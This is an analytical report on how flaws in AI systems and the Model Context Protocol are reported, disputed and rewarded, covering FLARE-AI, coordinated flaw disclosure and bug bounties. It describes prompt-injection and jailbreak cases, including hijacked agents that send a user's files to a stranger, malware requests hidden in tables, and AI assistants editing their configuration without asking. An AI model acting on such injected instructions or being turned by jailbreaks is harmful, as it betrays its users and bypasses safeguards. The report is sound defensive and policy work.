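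OX Security also overstates how quickly an upstream repair would work when it promises that one change would "instantly" protect every project. MCP has official SDKs in ten languages, so the repair would take ten changes, and each project would still have to install the new version. Many AI apps run outdated versions of Gradio, which shows how long that can take. Even so, a safer default would protect new projects from the start, which downstream patches cannot do.

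### Design choice or vulnerability?

The two sides agree about more cases than one would expect from their public argument. They disagree mainly about who is responsible when an application lets an outsider influence the command, and whether a user's click counts as real consent.

| Who decides the command | How the parties treat it |
|---|---|
| The developer, in the source code | Intended use, on both sides |
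| An outsider, through a public application | A vulnerability in the application; OX Security also blames the SDK |
| An AI assistant that edits the configuration after one click by the user | OX Security calls it vulnerable; several assistants' developers do not |
| An AI assistant that edits the configuration without asking | A vulnerability with a CVE identifier, in the case of Windsurf |

Windsurf is an AI-assisted code editor. According to OX Security, other coding assistants had the same weakness but required at least one user action first, even if the user did not know what the change would do. Their developers did not consider this a vulnerability, because the user had explicitly allowed the change. Cursor replied that the user must click to accept it. Whether a weakness gets a CVE identifier can therefore depend on one click, although the click protects only users who understand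 what they are accepting.

According to OX Security, vendors who rejected the reports gave one of three reasons. Some said their product exists to let users run code. Others said they only supply the connection and developers are responsible for what they build on it. The rest said the code runs in a sandbox and cannot reach other people's data. The researchers accept this, although an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the origin of traffic.

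Most of these answers apply the same test, which is whether anybody gained a power they did not already have. Someone who sets the configuration and is already entitled to run programs on the machine crosses no boundary by running one. OX Security instead judges the design by its results. In its view, if many developers make the same mistake with the same tool, including some who knew about the danger, the tool's design leads people to make it and the tool's author should change it.

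The CVE Program's definition favours the first test because it requires a breach of a security policy, but that policy may be implicit, so this is open to argument. OX presents its ten CVE identifiers as the effects of one root cause. Their number doesn't settle the question either, because the CVE rules would give each product its own identifier even if the SDK were sound, as with the unsafe loaders in the Heron case.

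The first test is probably better for deciding what gets an identifier, since people can apply it without first agreeing on how much care to expect from developers, but it is a poor guide to what a designer should improve. A design can work as specified and still contribute to the same accident in a dozen products, and its author can make that accident less likely in all future products. Anthropic could have accepted responsibility for doing so without calling stdio a vulnerability.

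### What has changed in MCP

OX Security directed its complaint at Anthropic, but Anthropic had given MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware reports. The transfer came a few weeks before the researchers' first report. A finder who wants the design changed may now have to persuade maintainers from several organisations, even if people still think of the protocol as one company's product.

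Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, in its July 2026 version, directs finders to report vulnerabilities in the specification or any official SDK privately on GitHub. The maintainers who receive a report check whether other SDKs have the same fault, so that they can publish the repairs together. If the specification itself is defective, they take the matter to its maintainers. According to the project's description of its groups, a Security Interest Group handles disclosure questions that do not fit one code repository, and a separate working group on transports is responsible for the isolation of stdio programs.

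The policy also states the maintainers' position on stdio. The SDK does not protect the application and the local server from each other, and stdio "is not a sandbox". Reports that one can only crash or stall the other are out of scope, but a sandbox escape is in scope. Developers who read the policy now know which protection they must supply themselves. It also shows how a designer can recast a disputed weakness as documented behaviour. The published summary covers a hostile application or a hostile server, whereas many of OX's cases involve a legitimate application that passes on a stranger's command.

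MCP Playground, which sells a scanner for MCP servers, still described the SDK as unpatched in July.

### Remote servers and their missing owners

The argument for an upstream repair is stronger for MCP servers on the public internet, because finders struggle to reach many of their owners. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a survey by an independent researcher, covers only these remote servers, not stdio ones. Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including package registries and internet-wide scans, and confirmed 640 working servers in four scans in July 2026. An automated tool then tested 414 of them for faults such as command injection and missing access checks. Padilla reviewed the most likely findings by hand and filed 68 security advisories. At the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were still under embargo.

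Most of the owners were individual developers, and many had no security contact. When GitHub's private reporting was unavailable, Padilla opened a public issue in the project's repository instead. Some owners patched the problem within 24 hours, others did not answer for weeks, and a few had abandoned code that was still running. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 were gone three days later. A finder may therefore write to the owner of a server that no longer exists, while the same faulty code may reappear at another address.

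Padilla follows a 90-day embargo but describes only about ten weeks of research, so the 19 public advisories probably came out early, after the maintainers had acknowledged them. However, the paper elsewhere describes 90 days as the minimum.

Of the 414 tested servers, 380 lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access to an account. Padilla blames the defaults for this weakness, the most common one found. MCP's designers designed it first for local servers, where the operating system separates users, and later added remote connections without requiring a login. Padilla wants the SDKs to turn OAuth on by default for remote servers, so that developers would have to deliberately turn it off.

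The figure of 380 may overstate the problem, because a server without OAuth may still require a password or key. In the third scan, Padilla counted 106 servers out of 464 that let anyone use their tools without credentials. Padilla also reports testing only servers that had no authentication requirement, which would raise the share without OAuth. But even 106 open servers in one scan is a lot, and requiring a login by default is easier to justify than filtering stdio, since few developers mean to offer their tools to the whole internet.

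A better default would not remove the need for the other disclosures. In the three cases Padilla describes in detail, a server's author had failed to check input to a database, a web address or a model's instructions, and each flaw needed its own repair.

### When several designs share the same mistakes

Similar faults sometimes appear in designs that have no common author. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) examined three systems through which AI agents find services and pay for them: Coralos, Fetch.ai's uAgents and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Louck reports 11 findings in Coralos, 8 in Fetch.ai and 14 in AP2, one of which is a chain of three others. Most of the Coralos findings come from attacks on running systems, and most of the others from analysis of the published code.

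Louck separates attacks that depend on the AI model from those that work with any model. For example, a false instruction in a marketplace listing may work on one model but not another, so a better model can help. In Coralos, each agent's secret key was part of a web address that the default settings wrote to a log. Anyone who could read the log could take over the agent's session, and a better model would not prevent this.

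This distinction helps a finder decide whether to write to the model's developer or the protocol's designer. It does not separate vulnerabilities from design choices, because stdio also launches programs regardless of the model. But stdio has to launch programs to be useful, whereas a log is useful without secret keys. The Coralos fault would count as a vulnerability under both the maintainers' test and OX's.

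There were three designs, so there was no single upstream repair to request. Louck published descriptions of the findings on 27 July but withheld the attack code and its exact targets until 4 October under coordinated disclosure. Ten of the eleven Coralos findings were still present in the next version that Louck checked.

Louck also built a separate program that operators can place between their agents and the payment services, without any change to the three platforms. In Louck's own tests, it stopped the attacks visible to it in four of five model-independent classes and gave only a warning in the fifth. Operators can therefore protect themselves while the designers decide what to do, but each operator has to find out about the program and install it.

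## The view that AI flaws need their own reporting system

Faster registries and safer protocols help against hostile files and careless code, but they don't help someone who notices that a hiring model ranks women below equally qualified men, since there is no upload to remove and often no faulty line of code to correct. Cattell and colleagues argue that such problems need their own reporting process. They use a definition of a vulnerability from the CVE Program that covers only weaknesses somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that an attacker must be able to read data, change it or put the system out of action. The programme's present wording, about behaviour that violates a security policy, is looser, but a biased hiring model would still rarely fit.

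People also expect machine-learning models, unlike ordinary software, to make mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one missed email, and even thousands may lead only to a routine update of the training data. However, a reliable method for getting past the filter is worth reporting, and some outputs are unacceptable even once. Many other reports need statistical evidence, because ten biased answers may mean that the model is biased or that the reporter searched for biased answers. Developers can also change a hosted model without a visible version number, and outsiders may then be unable to reproduce the fault.

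Jailbreaks are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards should block. They raise a different problem because one that works on a company's chatbot often works on its rivals' too. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, so the finder has to write to every company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to tell a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* says that finders tend instead either to email one developer, after which nobody hears of the flaw again, or to post the flaw on social media to shame the company.

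The main task in handling a bias report is judging whether the model is at fault, while for a jailbreak report it is getting the report to several companies. Advocates of a separate system want it to do both, and so far they have made more progress on delivering reports than on judging fault.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues published their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in 2024. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so what counts as a flaw depends on what the developer has promised. The developer records these promises in an extended model card, a public document that describes the model. Its intent section contains a mission statement and, where possible, measurements. The maker of an image generator might state that its pictures are safe for children and show each profession with the demographic mix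 found in the United States. A user who gets too few female surgeons can then compare the pictures with that statement. The scope section lists known faults that the developer does not expect to repair within a year, and people who find these faults cannot report them.

A report would go through these steps:

1. The finder submits sample inputs, with the outputs that the model should not have given, and explains how they contradict the card.
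2. The developer checks that the samples support the claim.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is within scope and against the stated intent. If the samples look skewed, it can reject the report or ask for more data.
4. The finder can appeal against a rejection to an independent panel, which can inspect confidential data that the finder may not see.

After a report succeeds, the samples join the developer's own tests for later versions, because a repaired fault can come back.

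The panel is the biggest departure from current practice. Finders whose reports a vendor rejects usually go public, but Cattell and colleagues think going public works badly for claims of bias. Outsiders often cannot tell a sound claim from a slanted one, and the company alone may have the data to settle the question. They expect few cases to reach the panel, as with disputes over CVE identifiers. That may be optimistic, since people disagree about political bias far more than about whether a program allows unauthorized access.

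The model card is a weaker part of the scheme because the developer writes it, and a developer who promises little in it has few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues contrast the detailed card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for Mistral's base model, which Mistral intended others to fine-tune and build into larger systems. They propose a "common use" clause, which would bring a use within scope once it passes some threshold, such as a share of users or a number of deployments, even if the developer never planned for it. They don't specify the threshold. The clause would be hard to apply to an open-weight model because nobody can see what people do with downloaded copies, and a stranger who modifies a copy may not publish a card.

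The proposal was tried at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. Participants received model cards, wrote statistical reports on flaws and could take disputes to a panel. Longpre and colleagues think the event showed that the process is feasible at scale. However, the plan relied on vendors to review and answer the reports, so the trial could not show what happens when a developer refuses.

### The 2025 proposal and the missing permissions

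*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by Longpre, Liang and others, focuses more on why so few outsiders report flaws than on who judges them. It names three obstacles: AI researchers have no habit of reporting flaws, few places to send reports, and no legal protection when they test other people's systems. It recommends that finders file standard reports and that developers open disclosure programmes that can also handle flaws that transfer between models. It also recommends that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. The summary in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) adds bounties for flaws and a central organisation that would sort reports and coordinate the affected parties.

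HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. A researcher who wants to test a jailbreak on four companies' chatbots therefore needs this agreement from all four, and a cautious one may test only one chatbot.

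### What FLARE-AI's designers found and built

FLARE-AI turns the standard report from the 2025 proposal into a working website. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Three allow anonymous reports, nine provide a way to disclose flaws publicly, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. The OECD's system is a framework that some governments use internally, and it has no public form yet.

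| Reporting system | What it accepts | Fields in total | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 23–29 | Yes |
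| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 17–30 | Yes |

The eight systems that coordinate include programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The survey recorded whether an organisation had a process for sharing reports, which it might rarely use, so this result is consistent with the finding that developers seldom tell their competitors anything.

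The survey also found gaps in the information the forms collect. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients consider this critical when deciding what to handle first. Most forms collect little more than the model's name, but developers also need the version and how the reporter accessed it, since people can use Claude, for instance, through a website, an API or another company's product.

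Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Some were security researchers who tried out prototypes by reporting flaws they had found earlier. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted detail, so the designers made one that grows only when the answers call for it. It opens with three questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
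- Could somebody with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The answers about harm and intent determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A report about the hiring model would be a real-world incident if somebody had already missed out on a job because of the model, and a hazard if not, and neither type has to involve an attacker.

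Every report must contain six items: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier need not reveal a name. A report can have up to 30 fields in total. The others include the steps to reproduce the flaw, a session number that helps the developer find the conversation in its logs, and the finder's plans to publish.

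The website turns the answers into a file in JSON, a common format that labels each piece of information, so the recipient's software can sort the report without anyone retyping it. An extended format, JSON-LD, adds links between the pieces, for example from a model's name to its developer. The routing uses these labels to match each model in the report to its developer, add coordinators and databases that deal with that type of flaw, and propose a list of recipients to the reporter, who makes the final choice.

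### One jailbreak, four developers

Suppose a researcher discovers that four companies' chatbots will write malware if the request is hidden inside a table. Without FLARE-AI, she has to find and fill out four different forms. With it, she reports that nobody has been harmed yet, that someone could use the flaw maliciously, and that no abuse material is involved, which makes the flaw a vulnerability. She then names the four models and their versions, pastes in the table once, and gives a publication date 30 days away.

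The website then lists the four developers, CERT/CC and perhaps a public database as suggested recipients. She would do well to leave out the database for now. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would give databases only the public part of a report, but leaving the database out removes any risk that it will leak the table.

In full operation, everyone on the list would receive the same report on the same day. But the demo that Zhu and colleagues released on 1 July 2026 delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to take them. For the others, the researcher gets a list and a file that she has to send herself. She still avoids writing the report four times, unless a developer insists on its own form.

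CERT/CC may be the most useful recipient. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's case platform. Staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report that arrives there. If a report warrants the effort, they arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that have built the models into their products. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the response team, says that a finder who spots a problem in one system does not look for the same weakness across all vendors. Her staff might find it in a chatbot that the researcher never tried.

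However, the form cannot settle the timing of disclosure. If one developer blocks the trick within a week and announces it, attackers can use the trick against the other three. A FLARE-AI report can include a request for an embargo, but the four companies still have to accept it and somebody has to enforce it. This ordinary coordination work will probably take longer than filling in the forms.

The routing also assumes that the finder can name the system and that the system has a known developer. Flaws can spread through fine-tuned models, shared training data or dependence on another company's API, and Longpre and colleagues leave such flaws for future development. A finder is least likely to know whom to tell in these cases, so FLARE-AI does not yet help much when the affected party is a community or the author of an altered copy.

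It is also too early to say whether the system speeds up repairs. The team has not yet measured its effect on how many people report flaws, how quickly recipients sort the reports, or how well they coordinate. The launch post includes no count of reports, and no uptake figures appear to have come out since.

### When the evidence is illegal

People who report flaws normally attach proof. When the proof is child sexual abuse material, attaching it can be a crime, because possessing or sending such material may be a strict-liability offence, which applies whatever the person's intentions. A researcher who saves an image to show that a generator produces such material may therefore break the law, as may a colleague who forwards it. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its reporting form, although Google directs researchers to a separate page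 for illegal content.

FLARE-AI blocks the normal submission as soon as the reporter answers yes to the question about such material, and directs them to the proper authorities, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Child-safety organisations that took part in the consultation recommended two tracks, in which the authorities would receive the prompts and images and FLARE-AI would accept a separate report with all sensitive material removed. Some experts also wanted that report to exclude free text and contain only fields that identify the model and state that a risk exists.

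The published design excludes both kinds of report. This protects the reporter, but it means the developer has to learn of the problem from someone else, even though only the developer can retrain a hosted model or strengthen its filters. A stripped-down report seems worth adding if lawyers in the relevant countries agree it is safe to send.

### Would existing disclosure be enough?

Defenders of existing CVD can point out that AI systems are software, and that the security field already knows how to handle many vendors at once. McIlvenny wants AI researchers to join the field, learn what they can and "change it where it needs to be changed". Longpre and colleagues agree that AI flaw reporting does not yet make full use of CERT/CC, MITRE and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They also cite CERT/CC's 2024 account of its lessons from machine-learning cases.

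Existing disclosure practices have also handled flaws in models themselves. In 2023, researchers found a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data. According to Cattell and colleagues, the researchers told OpenAI privately and published after the customary 90 days.

It is harder to predict whether a model flaw will get a CVE identifier, and early decisions followed no obvious rule. Proofpoint's email security filter revealed enough about its scores for outsiders to train a copy of the model and use it to practise getting past the original. That flaw received an identifier, CVE-2019-20634, and the remedy was to reveal less information. In 2019, CERT/CC also published a note on Cylance, an antivirus product whose model attackers could fool by adding extra data to a malicious file. The Cylance flaw got no identifier, although it gave attackers a more direct way past the product.

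Longpre and colleagues write that only two machine-learning CVEs exist. They must be using a narrow definition, because OX Security alone lists twelve for products that use MCP. Faults in the software around a model get CVE identifiers much as other software faults do, but it is unclear whether bad behavior by the model itself qualifies.

The defenders seem to be right about jailbreaks that work on several models. Coordinators already deal with flaws that involve an attacker and several vendors, and FLARE-AI passes reports of these jailbreaks to them. Bias is different because CERT/CC's form accepts only vulnerabilities, and an embargo on a report of bias may protect only the developer.

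Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit AI evaluator published in August 2026, treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently. Transluce generally tells developers first about security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, and normally publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. For behavioural flaws, such as sycophancy, manipulation or hate speech, it decides case by case and may give no advance notice. There may be no specific fix to wait for, and publication may help consumers choose a safer product while being of little use to attackers.

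One problem with the policy is that Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific and feasible technical fix, and some universal jailbreaks may have none. Still, sorting reports by whether secrecy would protect anyone is more practical than sorting them by whether the product contains AI. This approach also suggests that the flaws most in need of a new reporting system are those for which an embargo is least useful.

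### Floods of reports and stores of flaws

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, thinks FLARE-AI could be useful to many developers. But she warns that such schemes have to manage a large number of submissions, many of which may not be serious (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*).

A flood of worthless reports can keep serious ones from getting through. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, AI-written reports of imaginary vulnerabilities clogged Apple's review queue, and Apple responded with a cap on submissions and a 30-day waiting period. Bynario, an Italian startup, then could not report a serious macOS flaw because Apple had blocked further submissions from it. Apple has since contacted Bynario. The programme was for security bugs, so the flood came from how easy reports had become to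 write, not from a wide scope. FLARE-AI makes reports even easier to write, and it can send one worthless report to dozens of organisations.

The early questions and labels should at least let recipients filter out reports they don't handle, but they will not remove duplicates. Security researchers warned the team that near-identical reports, differing only by small changes to a prompt, could overwhelm the system, and suggested using software to detect similar reports.

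That suggestion conflicts with FLARE-AI's answer to another objection, that a shared store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues agree that this is a danger, so by default their system stores no reports. It creates the report, lets the reporter download it and sends it only where the reporter chooses. But a service that keeps no reports cannot compare new ones with earlier ones, so every recipient has to find the duplicates itself. The technical appendix also describes functions for retrieving reports and exporting them in bulk, which would require somebody to store them.

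Even without a central store of reports, each recipient holds a copy, so a report sent to ten organisations can leak from any of them. The least careful may be a small database operator with no security staff. The design avoids creating one large target, but a reporter who selects every recipient brings back much of the risk. For a jailbreak, it would be safer to send the working prompt only to the affected developers and a coordinator.

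Chowdhury's other concern is that a reporting scheme needs credible and authoritative organisations behind it. A bill that Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer announced in June 2026 could provide some of that backing. Knight reports that it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to develop standards for AI flaw reporting and maintain a central database. A developer would find a public entry in that database harder to ignore than an email from a stranger, though the agency would have to withhold details of unrepaired vulnerabilities. But official backing would not settle arguments about whether a model is biased. FLARE-AI has no equivalent of the panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed, so a developer that receives a report of bias can still decide on its own that nothing is wrong.

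## The view that company programmes are the right channel

When a flaw is in a hosted model, the developer can find the conversation in its logs, run the same prompt on the version that answered it, change the model or its filters for every user at once, and pay the finder. People who want reports to go through company programmes add that a published policy works much like a contract, because finders know in advance which tests the company allows and the company promises not to sue anyone who keeps to the rules.

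Company programmes do find vulnerabilities. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 between April 2023 and March 2026, or about eleven a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) cites earlier research which found that bounties bring companies more reports, often at a lower cost than internal security work.

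### How red teams, bounties and disclosure programmes differ

A company can also arrange for people to attack its model before a stranger does, a practice known as red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's collaboration. The testers may be employees, contracted specialists, or members of the public at events such as the large exercise at the DEF CON conference in 2023.

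A red team looks where the company asks it to. A bug bounty pays by results and lets the finder choose where to look within the stated scope. An unpaid vulnerability disclosure programme offers little more than an inbox and a set of rules for people who have found something and want to report it safely. The usual terms of these three channels differ most in what the finder may say afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Payment | What the finder may usually publish |
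|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Employees | Salary | What the employer approves |
| Contracted red team | Chosen specialists | A fee | What the contract allows |
| Public red-teaming event | Anyone who takes part | Nothing, or prizes | What the organiser's rules allow |
| Public bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules | A reward for each valid report | Details, once the company agrees |
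| Private bug bounty | Accepted applicants | A reward for each valid report | Often nothing about the findings |
| Unpaid disclosure programme | Anyone | None, though often public credit | Details, after a repair or an agreed date |

Red teaming cannot replace the other arrangements, because an outsider who finds a vulnerability has no way to report it to an organisation's red team. Majumdar and colleagues also think that most AI red teams work too narrowly, testing a finished model for bad answers while neglecting the application around it, the people who use it and the decision to build it. If nobody tracks the findings and checks the repairs, the exercise is only for show.

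### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a researcher reports an AI vulnerability. They took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm, and searched company websites, bounty platforms and security contact files for their disclosure policies. The sample includes the big model developers and makers of AI applications and data-science tools, but not volunteer projects.

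Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no channel for reports. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% had an unpaid programme, and 21 (8%) offered only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model developers did much better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI risks and only 8% lacking a channel. Among data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

The researchers then counted how often the policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope.

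| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction, which copies a model or its secrets | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection, which slips hostile instructions into text the model reads | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations, or invented answers | 1 | 6 | 14% |

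These percentages are based on very few mentions. "Model extraction 90%" means nine mentions out of ten, in a sample of 264 companies, most of which took no position. The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but the counts make it one in seven, or about 14%. Still, the order is plausible. Companies readily accept a report of a broken security rule, such as one customer reading another's data, whatever trick the attacker used, but they are reluctant to accept a report about something the model said.

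#### Three postures

Piao and colleagues sort companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies (17%) explain how to report at least some AI issues. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, publish detailed rules, examples or separate severity ratings. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists with little explanation. The last eight exclude AI issues from the bounty but accept unpaid reports through a form or email address. OpenAI was in this group in the data, which run to August 2025.

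The 115 "silent" companies (44%) have a reporting channel, but their policies don't mention AI. They may still act on AI reports. Cursor's policy was silent, but the company patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. For 49 of the silent companies, the platform that hosts the programme has added AI categories to the submission form, so a finder can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the company will accept the report.

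The remaining 103 companies (39%) are labelled "restrictive", which is a little unfair to most of them. Seven explicitly refuse AI reports, while the other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind. Many of the 96 may be young companies that have not set one up yet, and an email address would be an easy start.

#### Later than the research and the incidents

The first policy in the sample to mention AI was Tripadvisor's, in December 2018, which excluded it. Academics had been asking whether machine learning could be secure since 2006. The first academic model-extraction attack appeared in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first companies to say they would accept reports of such attacks, in 2023. The gap was much shorter for prompt injection. Asana, which makes work-management software, accepted reports of it in 2020.

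A company that mentioned these flaws late may already have accepted reports of them under its general rules, or dealt with them internally, so a late mention is weak evidence of late action. The mismatch between the problems that occur and the reports vendors accept is harder to dismiss. Piao and colleagues matched the vendors with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably exaggerates the share of visible, embarrassing failures. But even if the true share were half as large, company programmes would still be excluding a substantial part of the problems that occur.

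### What the large developers pay for

OpenAI has changed its approach since the study. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. These include attacks in which somebody else's text hijacks a user's agent, harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of information about the model's reasoning, and risks from the Model Context Protocol (OpenAI, 2026). General jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some biological jailbreaks, but only through programmes that finders must apply to join.

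| Programme | What it accepts | Top payment | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in its systems and products | $100,000 | Details, once OpenAI authorises it |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, account abuse and similar risks | $7,500 | Same rules as the security bounty, with additions |
| OpenAI biological bounty | Jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement |
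| Anthropic security bounty | Vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code | None named in the policy text | Details, after written confirmation |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Jailbreaks that work across a range of biological questions | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they take part |

OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced that the company had raised its maximum payment for security reports from $20,000. SecurityWeek gives the $7,500 figure for safety reports and adds that payment is at OpenAI's discretion. A company that pays thirteen times as much for the best security finding as for the best safety finding will probably get more effort on security, although a serious security hole may also take far more work to find.

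Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their rewards for jailbreaks that get past biological safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early invite-only round, according to its announcement, then $25,000, and now $35,000. OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026, when it also turned a temporary contest into an ongoing private programme called the Bio Bounty Program (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies want a "universal" jailbreak, a single technique that works on many harmful requests. To win the top reward in OpenAI's earlier contest, an entrant needed one prompt that got the model to answer all five of the contest's questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

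Anthropic's security bounty shows how much a company can settle by defining the scope of its programme. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It also states that one setting of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, lets the assistant edit any file in the working folder, and that other software may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the setting on. Several makers of coding assistants took a similar view of the user's click in the MCP dispute. Anthropic still welcomes reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, but it will probably close many as duplicates because it is working on a broader fix. This makes sense for an owner who wants to fix the cause once, but finders may not be paid for their work.

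Google and Microsoft also separate AI reports from ordinary ones. According to Piao and colleagues, Google had a dedicated channel for abuse risks and rated them by impact and probability. It accepted reports of model extraction because the weights can be valuable intellectual property, but rejected jailbreak reports, partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI flaws and changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mainly to adjust how it judged reports and how much it paid for them.

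Across the industry, companies that treated AI flaws separately from other vulnerabilities did not usually pay less for them. Of 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Why jailbreaks go to a different inbox

The terms of OpenAI's security bounty give the usual reason, which is that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. A programmer can correct the line of code that exposes a password, but a developer who trains a model to refuse one jailbreak may find that a slightly different wording still works. A bounty that paid for every wording would soon run out of money.

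That description fits jailbreaks in general, but the biological bounties are evidence that companies can pay for some of them. The company supplies a fixed set of questions, so it can check whether an attack succeeded. It asks for a method that works on many of those questions, so small variations are less of a problem. It can also strengthen a filter without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is aimed at its Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters around the model. So a company can run a bounty for content failures if it is willing to define the failure narrowly. Misinformation and political bias would be much harder to define this narrowly, and for those the companies' argument is stronger.

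Google's other reason is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That holds when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but not when someone gets instructions for a biological weapon, because the people at risk are outside the conversation. It also doesn't hold for an agent that reads a hostile web page and sends the user's files to a stranger, though companies usually class that as prompt injection and often accept reports of it.

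OpenAI's safety bounty accepts such hijackings only if they work at least 50% of the time. The rule saves reviewers from investigating flukes, and several companies in Piao and colleagues' study also reject AI reports that nobody can reproduce. But a hijacking that works one time in ten can still be dangerous. If an attacker can try it 20 times on the same person, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attacker who can reach thousands of people needs only one attempt on each. Programmes would do better to ask the finder for a success rate and the number of trials, and to judge the danger from how often an attacker could repeat the attempt.

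A separate inbox is not necessarily worse, since retraining a model is a job for researchers, and a bounty team that checks login pages may not know what to do with a biased answer. But the separate channel often offers no reward, and the finder may not know who reads it. Anthropic also gives two different email addresses for jailbreak reports, one in its bounty policy and another in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A finder can write to both, but the discrepancy would be easy to fix.

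### The price of the contract

Company programmes differ most from ordinary coordinated disclosure in their confidentiality terms. TechTarget reported in 2023 that OpenAI's new bounty forbade researchers to disclose what they submitted. It said researchers dislike such terms because they lose public credit and the company can fix a flaw without telling anyone. OpenAI's security terms now require secrecy until its security team authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for written confirmation.

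Neither arrangement has a hard deadline like Project Zero's. OpenAI's 90 days are an aim, and Anthropic's policy gives no date. If the company is slow, a finder who wants to stay within the rules can only keep asking.

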